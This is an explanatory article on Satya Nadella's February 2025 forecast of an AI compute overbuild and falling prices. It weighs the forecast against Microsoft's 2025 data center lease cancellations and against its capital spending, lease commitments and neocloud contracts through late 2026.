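# Satya Nadella's February 2025 forecast of an AI compute overbuild and falling prices

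## What Nadella predicted and how it can be checked

In February 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, predicted that the world would build too much computing capacity for artificial intelligence and that its price would fall. He made the forecast in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel released on 19 February. Microsoft was then one of the world's biggest buyers of AI hardware and the main supplier of computing to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so it was unusual for its chief executive to cheerfully predict a glut. Two days after the interview came out, the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had been dropping data center leases.

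Nadella said that "there will be overbuild", meaning more capacity than customers will rent at prices that cover its cost. He said he was thrilled to be "leasing a lot of capacity in '27, '28", because the only result of all the building would be that "the prices are going to come down". He called himself a "leaser", which could mean landlord or tenant, but he evidently meant tenant, since a landlord would have no reason to welcome falling rents.

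Nadella did not say how far prices would fall, how likely the fall was or when it would happen. He gave years only for the leasing. He also said "I build a lot, I lease a lot", so reading the forecast as a plan for Microsoft to lease instead of building overstates it.

### Who builds, owns and rents AI computing

A data center is a building with a very large power supply and cooling. Most of its cost is the equipment inside, mainly GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run cloud data centers worldwide, build some of their data centers and lease others from property developers. They use part of the computing power for their own products and rent out the rest. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, specialise in renting out GPUs, and hyperscalers are among their customers.

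Microsoft can therefore rent in two ways. Under a data center lease, it gets the building, power and cooling, and usually installs its own chips. These leases are long commitments. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported an average of 13 years left on its finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, and six on its operating leases, which they treat like rent. Under a capacity contract, a neocloud or another cloud company also supplies the chips.

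Renting computing instead of buying it protects a company against falling prices only if the contract is short or the company signs late. Suppose a company spends $100 on computing that it expects to rent out for $30 a year over five years. If the going rent halves after year two, it collects $105 instead of $150, and the electricity bill probably turns that into a loss. A tenant who signed for two years and then renewed at the lower rate pays $105 for the five years, while one who signed for all five at $30 a year pays the full $150. A lease that Microsoft signed in 2025 for a building due in 2027 would normally carry a rent agreed in 2025.

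The kind of contract also affects how much risk a company carries. When Nadella returned to the podcast in November 2025 (*Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*), Patel said that equipment that wears out in five or six years makes up 75% of a data center's total cost. A company that leases the building but buys the chips still carries the risk on that 75%. Nadella said he did not want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips. He added that later generations would need different power and cooling, so even the building could become outdated. He was open to leases, buildings made to order, or GPUs as a service, but only the last leaves another company with the worn-out chips.

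### An argument for restraint

Nadella made the forecast while answering a challenge from Patel. Nadella had said that the real benchmark for AI was "the world growing at 10%". Patel replied that the world economy is about $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion a year. He asked whether, if computing were the bottleneck, Microsoft should be spending $800 billion instead of the $80 billion it had planned for that fiscal year.

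Nadella accepted the logic but not the conclusion. He meant 10% growth as the level AI would have to reach before anyone compared it to the Industrial Revolution, and he said rich countries were growing at about 2%, or by his reckoning zero after inflation. Microsoft had already taken the risk of building before customers arrived, but he said that "at some point, the supply and demand have to map". He wanted proof that earlier investment had produced demand before he invested more, "maybe exponentially even", though he didn't expect the two to match at every moment. He therefore watched Microsoft's revenue from inference (running trained models for customers) as a "governor", or limit, on how fast it invested. Patel had put the company's AI revenue at $13 billion a year. In November 2025, Nadella repeated to Semafor that a company may build ahead of demand if it has a sensible plan for where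 the demand will come from.

Patel then cited two precedents: railway builders had not waited for ticket revenue, and Microsoft had backed OpenAI in 2019, before there were any products to sell. "There was a lot of money lost," Nadella said of the railways. Earlier in the interview, Patel had noted that people call the data center build-out a bubble, but that today's internet rests on what the dot-com boom left behind. Nadella returned to this comparison when he discussed the overbuild. Those who build in a boom can lose their money, while those who come later get the railway or the network cheaply. Nadella wanted Microsoft to be partly in the second group.

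His reasoning, with the gaps filled in, goes like this:

1. Everyone has learned that AI needs more energy and more compute. "The memo has gone out," as he put it.
2. Companies race to build, and countries put in capital as well.
3. Sites take years to finish, so a lot of capacity arrives at once and overshoots what customers will pay for. (Nadella asserted the overshoot; the mechanism is the usual one in industries with long building times.)
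4. Rents fall, and a company that left part of its future needs unbuilt can fill them cheaply.

The third step is the weak one. A race to build produces a glut only if the builders can get enough chips and electricity, and by the autumn of 2025 Nadella doubted that they could. Tom's Hardware quoted him telling another podcast that nobody can really predict these cycles of supply and demand, and that his biggest problem was power, "not a compute glut". The strategy also depends on other companies not following it, because if every hyperscaler held back in the hope of renting cheaply from the rest, none would build the surplus that lowers rental prices.

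### Can use soar while prices fall?

In the same interview, Nadella predicted enormous growth in demand. He said AI agents would "exponentially increase compute usage" because one person's instruction sets off programs that call many more programs. He also defended Jevons' paradox, which he had invoked on LinkedIn three weeks earlier ("Jevons paradox strikes again!") when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost little to make (Fortune, 2025).

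The idea comes from the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons. As Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) recounts, optimists in Britain expected better steam engines to save coal. Jevons replied that a better engine makes each turn of a wheel cheaper, so industry finds more uses for turning wheels. The added use offsets some of the coal savings and might exceed them. Nadella makes the same argument about GPUs, but his post omits the column's point that total use can go up or down.

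Patel doubted that price was holding anyone back. He already paid about two cents per million tokens, the fragments of text AI companies use to measure usage, and would have paid 100 times as much for a smarter model. Nadella answered that models had to become both better and cheaper. He pointed to India, where Microsoft had sold little database software for customers' own servers but built a far larger business once customers could pay for cloud services based on use.

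None of this contradicts the price forecast so far. If rents fall and customers use more as a result, both predictions come true. They are harder to reconcile if demand grows at every price, as it would with agents. Suppose customers rent 100 GPUs at $2 an hour and, for simplicity, spend the same total whatever the rent.

| GPUs available | Total customers will spend per hour | Rent per GPU-hour |
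|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $2 |
| 200 | $200 | $1 |
| 200 | $400 | $2 |
| 200 | $600 | $3 |

If capacity doubles and nothing else changes, use doubles and the rent halves from $2 to $1, as Nadella forecast. If agents also double the amount of compute customers want at any given price, the rent stays at $2. If they triple it, the rent rises to $3 even though capacity has doubled.

More generally, if supply grows by a factor *s* and demand at the old price grows by a factor *d*, the rent changes by a factor of (*d*/*s*)^(1/*e*). Here *e* is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price drops 1%. At an elasticity of 2, for example, doubling the supply alone cuts the rent by 29%. Elasticity affects only the size of the change. The direction depends on whether supply outgrows demand, and Nadella gave no growth rate for either that would settle it.

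Jevons' paradox makes his price forecast harder to fulfil. If better software gets *a* times as many tokens out of each GPU-hour, and token prices fall in step, customers' demand for GPU-hours at a given rent changes by a factor of *a*^(*e*−1). If the elasticity *e* is above one, efficiency raises the demand for GPUs and pushes rents up. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated this elasticity from day-to-day price differences between companies serving the same model, and got figures just above one. At 1.1, doubling the efficiency would raise demand for GPUs by only about 7%, so the paradox would have a weak effect. But this is a short-run estimate, so it cannot capture new uses that take years to develop, like the Indian cloud business. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) takes the more common view, based on such new uses, that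 demand should respond strongly enough for total spending to rise as prices fall.

Even a large fall in rents for computing capacity would both help and hurt Microsoft, which leases capacity from others and rents it out to customers. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July 2026 that revenue from Azure, its cloud business, had passed $100 billion in the year to June. Cheaper computing helps the company's own applications and research. On the capacity it rents to customers, it gains only if the rents it pays fall at least as much as the rents it charges, and the chips it already owns lose value either way. Predicting a glut could also help a company with leases to negotiate get lower rents.

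### Three claims and their tests

**There will be an overbuild.** Idle GPUs, empty buildings, and neoclouds renewing contracts at rents below their full cost would all support this forecast. Owners accept such rents because, once the chips are installed, any rent above running costs is better than leaving them off. One company cancelling leases is much weaker evidence, since another may want the space. Waiting lists and customers turned away are evidence against an overbuild. In June 2026 Nadella told the business newsletter Stratechery, in *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, that "we are supply-constrained" and that Microsoft was refusing to sell raw GPUs to new AI labs. This is good evidence against a glut at that date, but it can't refute the forecast, which had no deadline. The end of 2028 seems a fair deadline, given the years he named for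 leasing.

**Microsoft will lease a lot in 2027 and 2028.** This is the easiest claim to check, starting in January 2027. Leases that begin in those years and rising lease costs would support it. Capacity contracts would too, since Nadella spoke of leasing "capacity" and not buildings. Large cancellations would count against it, as would a shift to self-built sites that left renting a minor source. Microsoft's accounts already list signed leases that have not yet begun. These are a useful early sign, but BTW Media pointed out that they are not computing capacity that customers can use today. Nadella's word "thrilled" also implies that he expected to lease cheaply. If Microsoft leases heavily at high rents because it is short of space, the claim will be literally correct but the reasoning behind it will have been wrong.

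**Prices will come down.** He could have meant any of several prices:

- the rent of data center space, which landlords usually quote per kilowatt of power per month
- the price of a GPU-hour, the rent of one AI chip for one hour
- the price of tokens, which the users of AI models pay

Nadella made the remark right after mentioning leasing and "all the compute builds", so the natural reading is that he meant one of the two rents. But Patel immediately turned to tokens, saying "Speaking of prices coming down", and Nadella did not correct him.

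Judging the forecast by token prices would make it too easy to pass. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a GPT-4-class model had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, a decline that was well under way before Nadella spoke. They also found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly level as they moved to better models, so the result would depend on which price was used.

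GPU-hours are a better test because they are close to what the builders are adding and have quoted market prices. The comparison has to use the same chip on the same kind of contract, starting from February 2025. An ageing chip normally gets cheaper to rent as faster ones arrive, even without a glut, so a modest decline would be only weak evidence for Nadella's forecast. A rise in an ageing chip's rental price would be strong evidence against it for as long as the rise lasted.

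## The data center leases Microsoft dropped in early 2025

Microsoft dropped data center leases in early 2025, most likely because its business with OpenAI had changed, and other companies took over sites it gave up. At first, though, Nadella's forecast seemed to be coming true at his own company. On Friday 21 February 2025, TD Cowen's analysts told clients that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of data center capacity and might have more space than it needed. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reported that shares in the equipment makers Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy fell on the news.

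### What the analysts found

The industry measures data centers by the electric power they can draw, and 200 megawatts (MW) is enough for about two large ones. Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases* quoted TD Cowen as saying that Microsoft had cancelled leases with at least two private operators, slowed the conversion of "statements of qualification" into leases, and moved a considerable part of its international spending to the US. Statements of qualification are preliminary agreements, and nearly all of them lead to leases, so a tenant that stops converting them has probably changed its plans. eWeek's *Microsoft Cancels Some AI Data Center Leases Reportedly, Despite $80B Pledge* noted that TD Cowen had not made clear whether Microsoft was cancelling these deals or only delaying them.

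The analysts had already seen Microsoft give up at least five parcels of land and several deals of more than 100 MW each. It had also let letters of intent for more than 1,000 MW expire. These letters outline a possible lease without binding either side.

TD Cowen based all of this on "channel checks", in which analysts ask companies in the supply chain what a big customer is doing. A landlord knows whether a tenant has cancelled, but sees only its own deals and may have to guess at the tenant's reasons. Later statements supported TD Cowen's basic finding. Within two months, CoreWeave's chief executive said publicly that Microsoft had backed away from a proposed deal, and Microsoft confirmed that it was pausing projects in Ohio.

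Microsoft's reasons were less clear. On the Friday, the analysts said they didn't yet know why it was pulling back and that oversupply was only their interpretation. By Monday they stressed that OpenAI was moving work to Oracle, a rival cloud company, and called the overall effect on demand for leased data centers "net neutral". They also found that Microsoft was still looking for space in places where it already had data centers, according to de Sa-Mota's (2025) summary in *AI Daily*.

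Microsoft declined to comment on TD Cowen's findings, but its spokesperson said that it might "strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas" while continuing to grow in every region, and that it still planned to spend over $80 billion in the year to June. The spokesperson did not deny any cancellations, although Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* described Microsoft as having refuted the report. The unchanged budget is weak evidence against cancellations, because dropping a building due in 2027 would hardly affect spending before June 2025.

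### How much capacity Microsoft gave up

On 26 March, TD Cowen's analysts estimated that Microsoft had abandoned projects totalling 2 gigawatts (GW), or 2,000 MW, in the US and Europe over six months, ten times the earlier figure (Babu and Lamba, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*). They again described an oversupply, this time relative to Microsoft's "current demand forecast", and said that Google was taking up the capacity abroad and Meta in the US.

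Many investors took the 2 GW to be cancelled leases. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis corrected this a month later in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*. They wrote that the figure covered only letters of intent, and that Microsoft had walked away from considerably more than 2 GW of them. Microsoft had kept about 5 GW of binding leases on data centers that had yet to open. They thought the more important change was that Microsoft had frozen 1.5 GW of its own construction.

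| What happened | Capacity | Commitment | Opening date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft cancelled leases | about 0.2 GW | binding | unknown |
| Microsoft dropped letters of intent | more than 2 GW | not binding | 2027 or later |
| Microsoft froze its own building projects | 1.5 GW | its own sites | 2025–2026 |
| Microsoft kept leases | about 5 GW | binding | 2025–2028 |

The cancelled leases were small, equal to about 4% of those Microsoft kept. The letters of intent it dropped were a bigger cutback, but Microsoft had been reserving an unusually large amount of space. Patel and colleagues estimated that it had accounted for more than 60% of all newly leased capacity from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, and that it was then in talks with nearly every supplier. It could therefore give up some of that space without expecting demand to fall.

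The pause was large overall. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity by roughly a quarter, from 12–13 GW to about 9.5 GW. In November 2025, *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) put the paused capacity at over 3.5 GW. These are an outside firm's estimates, and Microsoft has not published comparable figures.

### What became of the paused projects

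By early April, Microsoft had halted talks or delayed work in Indonesia, Britain, Australia and three US states, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Microsoft pulls back on data centres from Chicago to Jakarta*. CoreWeave had found another buyer for the capacity Microsoft turned down. In North Dakota, talks had dragged on until Microsoft's exclusive right to negotiate lapsed, and the developer was in advanced discussions with other companies. The owner of a planned 210 MW data center in London's Docklands was still showing it to other possible tenants.

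A few days later, Microsoft halted a $1 billion project on three sites in Licking County, Ohio, and set aside two of them for farmland. O'Brien (2025), in *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*, quoted Noelle Walsh, the head of its cloud operations, as saying that Microsoft was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects". The pause lasted less than a year at two of the sites. Baxtel's directory *Microsoft* dates the ground-breaking at Heath to February 2026 and has work resuming at Hebron early that year. Microsoft's *Heath datacenter construction updates* (2026) describe crews still at work in July.

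The best-documented pause was at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft stopped work on two parts of its campus around the turn of 2025 while continuing the first phase. Microsoft said it was evaluating "scope and recent changes in technology" and what they meant for the design, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*. Sources had told TD Cowen that the paused data center was for OpenAI.

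Microsoft has since expanded well beyond that first phase. *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026) reports that the company's first data center there was fully operational by June 2026 and a second was under construction. The village had approved up to 15 more. In October, its planning commission backed a new layout for part of the expansion, which reduced the number of buildings from nine to seven but increased their total area from 5.2 million to 5.8 million square feet (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*).

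*Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and public filings to estimate that the campus had 369 MW of computing equipment in July 2026, and projects 2,263 MW by mid-2028. The projection looks optimistic because it has the second building running in February 2027, while Microsoft expects to finish that building in 2028. The images also show that workers regraded part of the site for a new design. This fits Microsoft's explanation for the pause, although Microsoft might well have used the time to redesign even if it had paused for another reason.

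### Why Microsoft pulled back

TD Cowen's analysts thought the loss of OpenAI's work had caused Microsoft's oversupply, though press reports often listed the two as rival explanations. Microsoft had leased space based on a forecast that included OpenAI's future needs. In January 2025, the two companies replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing with a right of first refusal. TD Cowen believed that Microsoft then chose not to take on more of OpenAI's training work, so its forecast fell and some of its space became surplus.

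That would be a surplus at one company, since OpenAI still needed the computing and got it elsewhere. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, called the pullback "pretty localised" and linked it to the OpenAI relationship, though he was selling computing capacity himself. This account explains why Microsoft retreated while its rivals were expanding. OpenAI did not leave Microsoft altogether, and a new commitment from OpenAI drove the growth in Microsoft's bookings in the first quarter of 2025.

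It is less clear whether Microsoft gave up this work entirely by choice. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that Microsoft lost OpenAI's huge "Stargate" contract partly because it built slowly. Oracle had a data center running in Abilene, Texas, about 16 months after breaking ground, while Microsoft's first phase in Wisconsin was still not operational after more than two years. But the researchers think Microsoft also chose to let the contract go, because OpenAI would have grown to nearly half of Azure's revenue, at lower returns than Microsoft was used to.

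Delays in power and construction probably explain some of the cancelled leases, and a TD Cowen note said Microsoft used them to justify cancelling. Such delays can also be a convenient way out of a contract. The analysts noted that Meta had used the same tactic when it cut back its metaverse plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases* (2025). Delays can't explain the whole pause, because SemiAnalysis found that Microsoft had also frozen its own projects that already had power and permits.

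### Too much capacity or too little?

On its earnings call of 30 April 2025, Microsoft (2025) told investors that it had no capacity to spare, which suggests that it did not have too much earlier that year. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, had hoped that supply would match demand by the end of June, but she now expected AI capacity to stay tight after that. Nadella said that Microsoft would be "short power", which Hood explained as a shortage of data center space.

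This is good evidence against a surplus at that date but much weaker evidence about the letters of intent, because a company can be short of space this year and still have reserved too much for 2027. The projects Microsoft had frozen may have made the shortage worse, since some were due to open in 2025.

On the same call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked Nadella about the dropped commitments and what he had meant by the risk of oversupply. Nadella replied that Microsoft had always adjusted what it built and leased. He said he did not want to be stuck with one big data center in one region when customers were all over the world, or with the wrong kind of capacity when workloads changed. He did not explain the oversupply risk.

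### Nadella's explanation in November 2025

Nadella explained the decision more fully when he returned to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, joined the interview and asked why Microsoft had given up sites that Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle then took.

Nadella's main reason was that he did not want Microsoft to be "a hoster for one company". He expected any customer as large as OpenAI to run its own data centers eventually. He preferred a "fungible" fleet that could switch between training and serving many different models for many customers, and he did not want renting bare machines to a few AI labs to crowd out that business.

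Nadella also wanted to spread construction over time. He worried about depreciation on a single generation of chips, and he said Nvidia had started releasing new generations faster. He asked whether he wanted to "overbuild" 3.5 GW in 2027 or spread it over 2027 and 2028. By his account, Microsoft was postponing and redesigning some capacity, and he denied that it had simply decided not to build. He said that by then it was starting many more projects and renting as much capacity as it could.

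Dylan Patel objected that Microsoft could have built the 3.5 GW anyway and used it for Azure and its own products. Nadella answered that he might want the capacity elsewhere, such as India, the United Arab Emirates or Europe, where laws can require data to stay local. This is the least convincing part of his account, because Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list Britain, the Nordic countries and India among the places where Microsoft withdrew, and TD Cowen had reported that the company was moving money from abroad to the US. The worry about relying on OpenAI fits the outside evidence much better. SemiAnalysis judged Microsoft more harshly, concluding that it underestimated demand and then had to rent from neoclouds at a price that included their profit.

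### Do the cancellations support the forecast?

The dropped leases give Nadella's forecast very little support. In early 2025, Google, Meta and others were taking the space Microsoft left, which is evidence against a general glut at the time. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because Google and Meta were betting on future demand too, and Nadella expected the overbuild to come from companies racing to claim every available site.

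The pause is consistent with a plan to lease later at lower prices. The letters of intent were for capacity due in 2027 or later, so dropping them left some of Microsoft's needs unmet in the years Nadella named. But a company that had lost some of its biggest customer's future business would also have dropped them, whatever it thought about rents. Nadella did not say in either the April call or the November interview that Microsoft gave up space because he expected it to get cheaper. SemiAnalysis also dates the freeze on new leasing to mid-2024, more than six months before the forecast, so he may partly have been trying to make a decision his company had already made look good.

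Microsoft may also find little cheap space to lease if it waits. Hood told investors that data centers take two to three years to build, or as many as five to seven counting from the purchase of land. Most of the space Microsoft could lease in 2027 would therefore have to be under way by 2025, and the rivals taking the sites it had released wanted them for their own use. Nadella would get cheap space only if those rivals built more than they needed or developers built without a tenant.

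## How much Microsoft went on to build and lease

Microsoft pulled back only briefly in early 2025. By the summer of 2026, its quarterly capital expenditures (capex) were about double those of early 2025, and the rent it had agreed to pay on buildings not yet open had more than tripled in a year. It signed most of those leases during a shortage, when landlords had little reason to offer low rents, although Nadella had looked forward to leasing during a glut.

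### Spending on buildings and chips

Microsoft had planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in FY25, the fiscal year ending in June 2025. Its total capital expenditure that year was about $88 billion. The two figures are only roughly comparable because capital expenditure also includes spending unrelated to AI. Still, the dropped leases clearly did not lead to low spending that year, and spending rose quickly afterward.

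| Period | Capex ($bn) | Of which finance leases ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| FY25, average quarter | 22 | 5 |
| July–September 2025 | 34.9 | 11.1 |
| October–December 2025 | 37.5 | 6.7 |
| January–March 2026 (implied) | low 30s | about 1 |
| April–June 2026 | 41 | 5.6 |
| July–September 2026 | 45.2 | 7.4 |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | over 50 | – |

The January–March figures come from subtracting the other quarters from Microsoft's totals for longer periods. On that basis, capex for FY26 was roughly $145 billion, about two-thirds more than in FY25.

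Finance leases vary widely from quarter to quarter because Microsoft counts the full value of each one in the quarter it begins, so one large site can add billions. The yearly figures are steadier. Microsoft took on $24.6 billion of finance leases in FY26, up from $20.5 billion the year before. Most of the growth in capex that year therefore came from assets Microsoft bought or built itself.

Some of the extra money went to higher prices rather than more computing. Chips and other short-lived equipment made up about two-thirds of capex in April–June 2026 and three-quarters in July–September, and Microsoft told investors in July that component prices had risen. It also said it had opened 88 data centers in FY26, had added a gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter alone and was on track to roughly double its total capacity in two years.

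新浪网's *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Microsoft's capacity at about 12 GW and says the company plans to exceed 38 GW by 2032. These numbers are unconfirmed, but if they are right and SemiAnalysis measures capacity the same way, Microsoft has already passed the 9.5 GW that the firm forecast for 2028 after the pause.

### Leases that capex leaves out

A signed lease does not count toward capex until it begins, and an operating lease never does. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that a data center lease begins when the landlord hands over a usable building, with power and cooling. If a lease is signed in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029, it appears in a footnote to the accounts until then. The footnote gives the total of all future payments, without discounting for time.

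In June 2025, Microsoft had $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) reported that Microsoft added nearly $50 billion in a single quarter around the end of 2025. The total reached $196.6 billion in March 2026 and $329.1 billion in June, according to 中财网's *微软AI数据中心新租赁激增 单季超1300亿美元* (2026). That $132.5 billion increase was Microsoft's largest ever in one quarter, and it followed a pause in new leasing that had lasted for most of 2025.

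The annual report confirms the June 2026 figure of $329.1 billion for leases that had not yet begun. Microsoft expected them to begin between FY27 and FY33 and to run for one to 20 years. Some depended on conditions not yet met, so Microsoft may never owe part of that sum. Sean found that by November the latest expected start date had moved to FY34, either because Microsoft had signed more leases with distant start dates or because some existing ones had been delayed.

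As BTW Media noted, the $236.4 billion increase over the year is a change in a balance and doesn't show how much Microsoft signed. Leases drop out of the balance when they begin, and about $29 billion of leases, at their discounted value, began in FY26. Unless Microsoft also revised many older contracts upwards, it probably signed more than $236.4 billion of new leases.

Microsoft doesn't publish a yearly payment schedule for the $329.1 billion in new leases. If their average term were 13 years, the same as the time left on its current finance leases, they would cost about $25 billion a year. Its existing operating and finance leases cost about $15 billion in FY26. Its yearly lease costs could therefore more than double even if it signed nothing else, although the new leases will start over several years and the old ones will gradually expire.

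This makes Nadella's second claim, that Microsoft would lease a lot in 2027 and 2028, look very likely to come true. His reason for being thrilled about it, that prices would fall, looks much weaker, because Microsoft agreed to these leases before 2027, probably at rents fixed when it signed.

Microsoft's rivals have also committed to large leases. In August 2026, Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) counted $1.09 trillion of leases that had not yet begun at Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Three months later, Sean put the total at about $1.3 trillion, with Alphabet's share up 53% in one quarter. This is the race to build that Nadella described, and it could well end in an overbuild. The totals don't show whether it will, because they measure what the companies expect to need rather than what customers will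 pay for.

### Renting from neoclouds

Microsoft also rented computing from neoclouds. In September 2025, Nebius announced a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft. In October, Nscale agreed to supply about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at sites in the US and Europe. IREN, a former bitcoin miner, followed in November with a five-year, $9.7 billion contract, and Lambda announced a multibillion-dollar deal the same day.

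Under these contracts, another company is left with the worn-out chips, but Microsoft's price is fixed for five years, so if GPU rents fall in 2027, it will still be paying 2025 prices.

### Why the forecast for 2026 fell twice

In April 2026 Microsoft expected to spend about $190 billion on capex in calendar 2026, which covers the second half of FY26 and the first half of FY27. It lowered the forecast to about $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. These reductions alone do not show that demand was weakening.

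The July cut was a change in accounting. Microsoft had decided to assume that its data centers and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. Under US rules, a lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies often take to mean 75% or more. A 13-year lease covers 87% of a 15-year life but only 52% of a 25-year life. The same contract, for the same building and the same rent, can therefore move from finance lease to operating lease and vanish from capex. (There are other tests, including one based on the value of the payments, so not every lease moves.)

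Amy Hood said the company's investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged. Microsoft would still pay the rent, but the $15 billion had moved to a different part of its accounts.

The October cut came from late deliveries. Microsoft had expected to spend over $50 billion in July–September but spent $45.2 billion. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Hood attributed the shortfall to delays in capacity from other companies. She said some contracts for rented GPUs had slipped into the first half of 2027, and she expected spending to accelerate once the capacity arrived. Since the delays lowered capex, Microsoft must be treating at least some of the GPU contracts as finance leases.

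Microsoft doesn't seem to be hiding falling demand when it talks about delays. Azure grew 48% in the quarter, up from 43% the quarter before, and Hood forecast 49% to 50% for the next one. New commercial bookings did drop 12% from a year earlier, which she attributed to unusually large Azure commitments in the earlier period. The backlog of signed business was almost unchanged over the quarter at $677 billion, and still 73% larger than a year before.

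### A shortage with no end date

Microsoft repeatedly pushed back its estimate of when its capacity shortage would end. Hood first hoped that supply would catch up with demand by June 2025. In July 2025 she expected the shortage to last until December, and by October the company no longer expected relief before FY26 ended in June 2026, Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported. When that date came, Directions on Microsoft (2026) told customers to expect constraints for the foreseeable future. In October 2026 Hood said "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

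Cloud companies like to say they are sold out, so such statements deserve some suspicion. Microsoft's sales of extra capacity are better evidence of a shortage. In both quarters from April to September 2026, its engineers got more work out of existing chips, Microsoft sold the capacity this freed, and Azure grew faster than expected. If GPUs had already been idle, these efficiency gains would only have left more of them idle.

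The shortage depends on whom Microsoft chooses to serve. Nadella told investors in October that a few customers buying huge amounts of capacity was "not a business as far as I'm concerned". He would sell to them if the price was right and otherwise wait for a broader set of customers. So Microsoft can have unmet demand from AI labs and still worry about whether that demand will last.

Microsoft has still taken some of this business. According to Herrera, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. The commitment averages nearly $7 billion a year and passes some of the risk of a glut to Anthropic. It protects Microsoft only as long as Anthropic can pay, and a severe glut might well hurt AI labs too.

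### What Microsoft would do in a glut

In July 2026 Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Hood answered that chips are the largest cost and have fairly short lead times, so "if the demand environment changes, you just slow down" buying them. She said spending on land and buildings is also "actually quite flexible", because Microsoft can change the timing of construction. It could also use spare capacity for its own products, and it has customers in many industries and countries.

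Hood is right about chips that Microsoft has yet to order. Short-lived equipment made up about $34 billion of capex in July–September 2026, and Microsoft could cut that spending much faster than it could abandon half-finished buildings. Her answer doesn't apply to chips already installed, and it applies poorly to leases, because a landlord who has finished a building will expect rent even if the tenant leaves it empty. Murugaboopathy, who wrote the Reuters story, warned that the companies could be left paying for costly, long-lived capacity that is "difficult to shed".

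Contract lengths add to this risk. The contracts in Microsoft's backlog last 2.3 years on average, while its finance leases have an average of 13 years left. Customers will probably renew in a growing market, and many have done so for decades. In a glut, they could renew at lower prices or move to a competitor while Microsoft still had ten years left on its leases, which is the reverse of the position Nadella wanted in February 2025.

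Nadella added a historical comparison to Hood's answer: "All of us are reading this 1873 as the book to be read." In September 1873 the American bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds to finance the Northern Pacific Railway. The failure set off a panic that closed the New York Stock Exchange for ten days. Many railways had borrowed to lay track well before there was enough traffic to use it. Dozens of them went bankrupt in the long depression that followed, but later owners made good use of the track.

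In the podcast, Nadella had talked about railways from the point of view of those who come after the crash, but by July 2026 he was talking about them from an owner's point of view. He said the lessons were to have the right products and a broad mix of customers, and to "run an efficient railroad". He expected ups and downs in the cycle but no reversal of the long-term shift to AI.

Microsoft is financially much stronger than the Northern Pacific was. It had $18.6 billion of cash left over in July–September 2026 after paying for property and equipment, and it expects this free cash flow to stay positive for the rest of FY27. Other companies have less spare cash, and Herrera noted that Meta's free cash flow had just turned negative. Microsoft would probably survive a crash and might pick up cheap capacity from weaker companies, but it would still be paying for plenty of expensive capacity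 of its own.

### The contracts in doubt in autumn 2026

Reports of a new pullback by Microsoft appeared in the autumn of 2026. In early November, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that the company was reviewing its relationships with neoclouds, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). According to other press reports that season, Microsoft was backing away from an Nscale project in Britain, leaving an option on capacity in Texas unused and ending a rental from Oracle. As in early 2025, the reports raised the question of whether Microsoft had more computing than it needed.

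Delay is the best-supported explanation. A customer that has planned its sales around a delivery date has good reason to review a supplier that misses it, and Hood had confirmed late deliveries about a week earlier. At least one supplier was clearly behind. EconoTimes reported that IREN had moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI revenue into 2027. IREN brought in $200 million in its latest quarter, an annual rate of $800 million, about a fifth of the target.

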